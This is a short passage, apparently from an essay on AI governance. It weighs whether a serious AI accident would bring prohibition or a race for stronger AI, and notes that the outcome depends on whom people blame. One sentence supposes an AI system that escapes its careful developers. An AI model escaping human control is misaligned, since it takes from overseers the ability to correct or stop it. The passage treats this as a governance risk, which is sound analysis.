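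A worse accident might cause enough fear to produce a real prohibition, or it might persuade governments that they needed stronger AI to defend themselves. The outcome would depend largely on whom people blamed. If they blamed one careless company, its competitors could promise to be more careful and carry on. If the system had plainly escaped from careful people, leaders would have better reason to think that success itself was the danger. In the game, that belief restrains them even when nobody can punish a breach.
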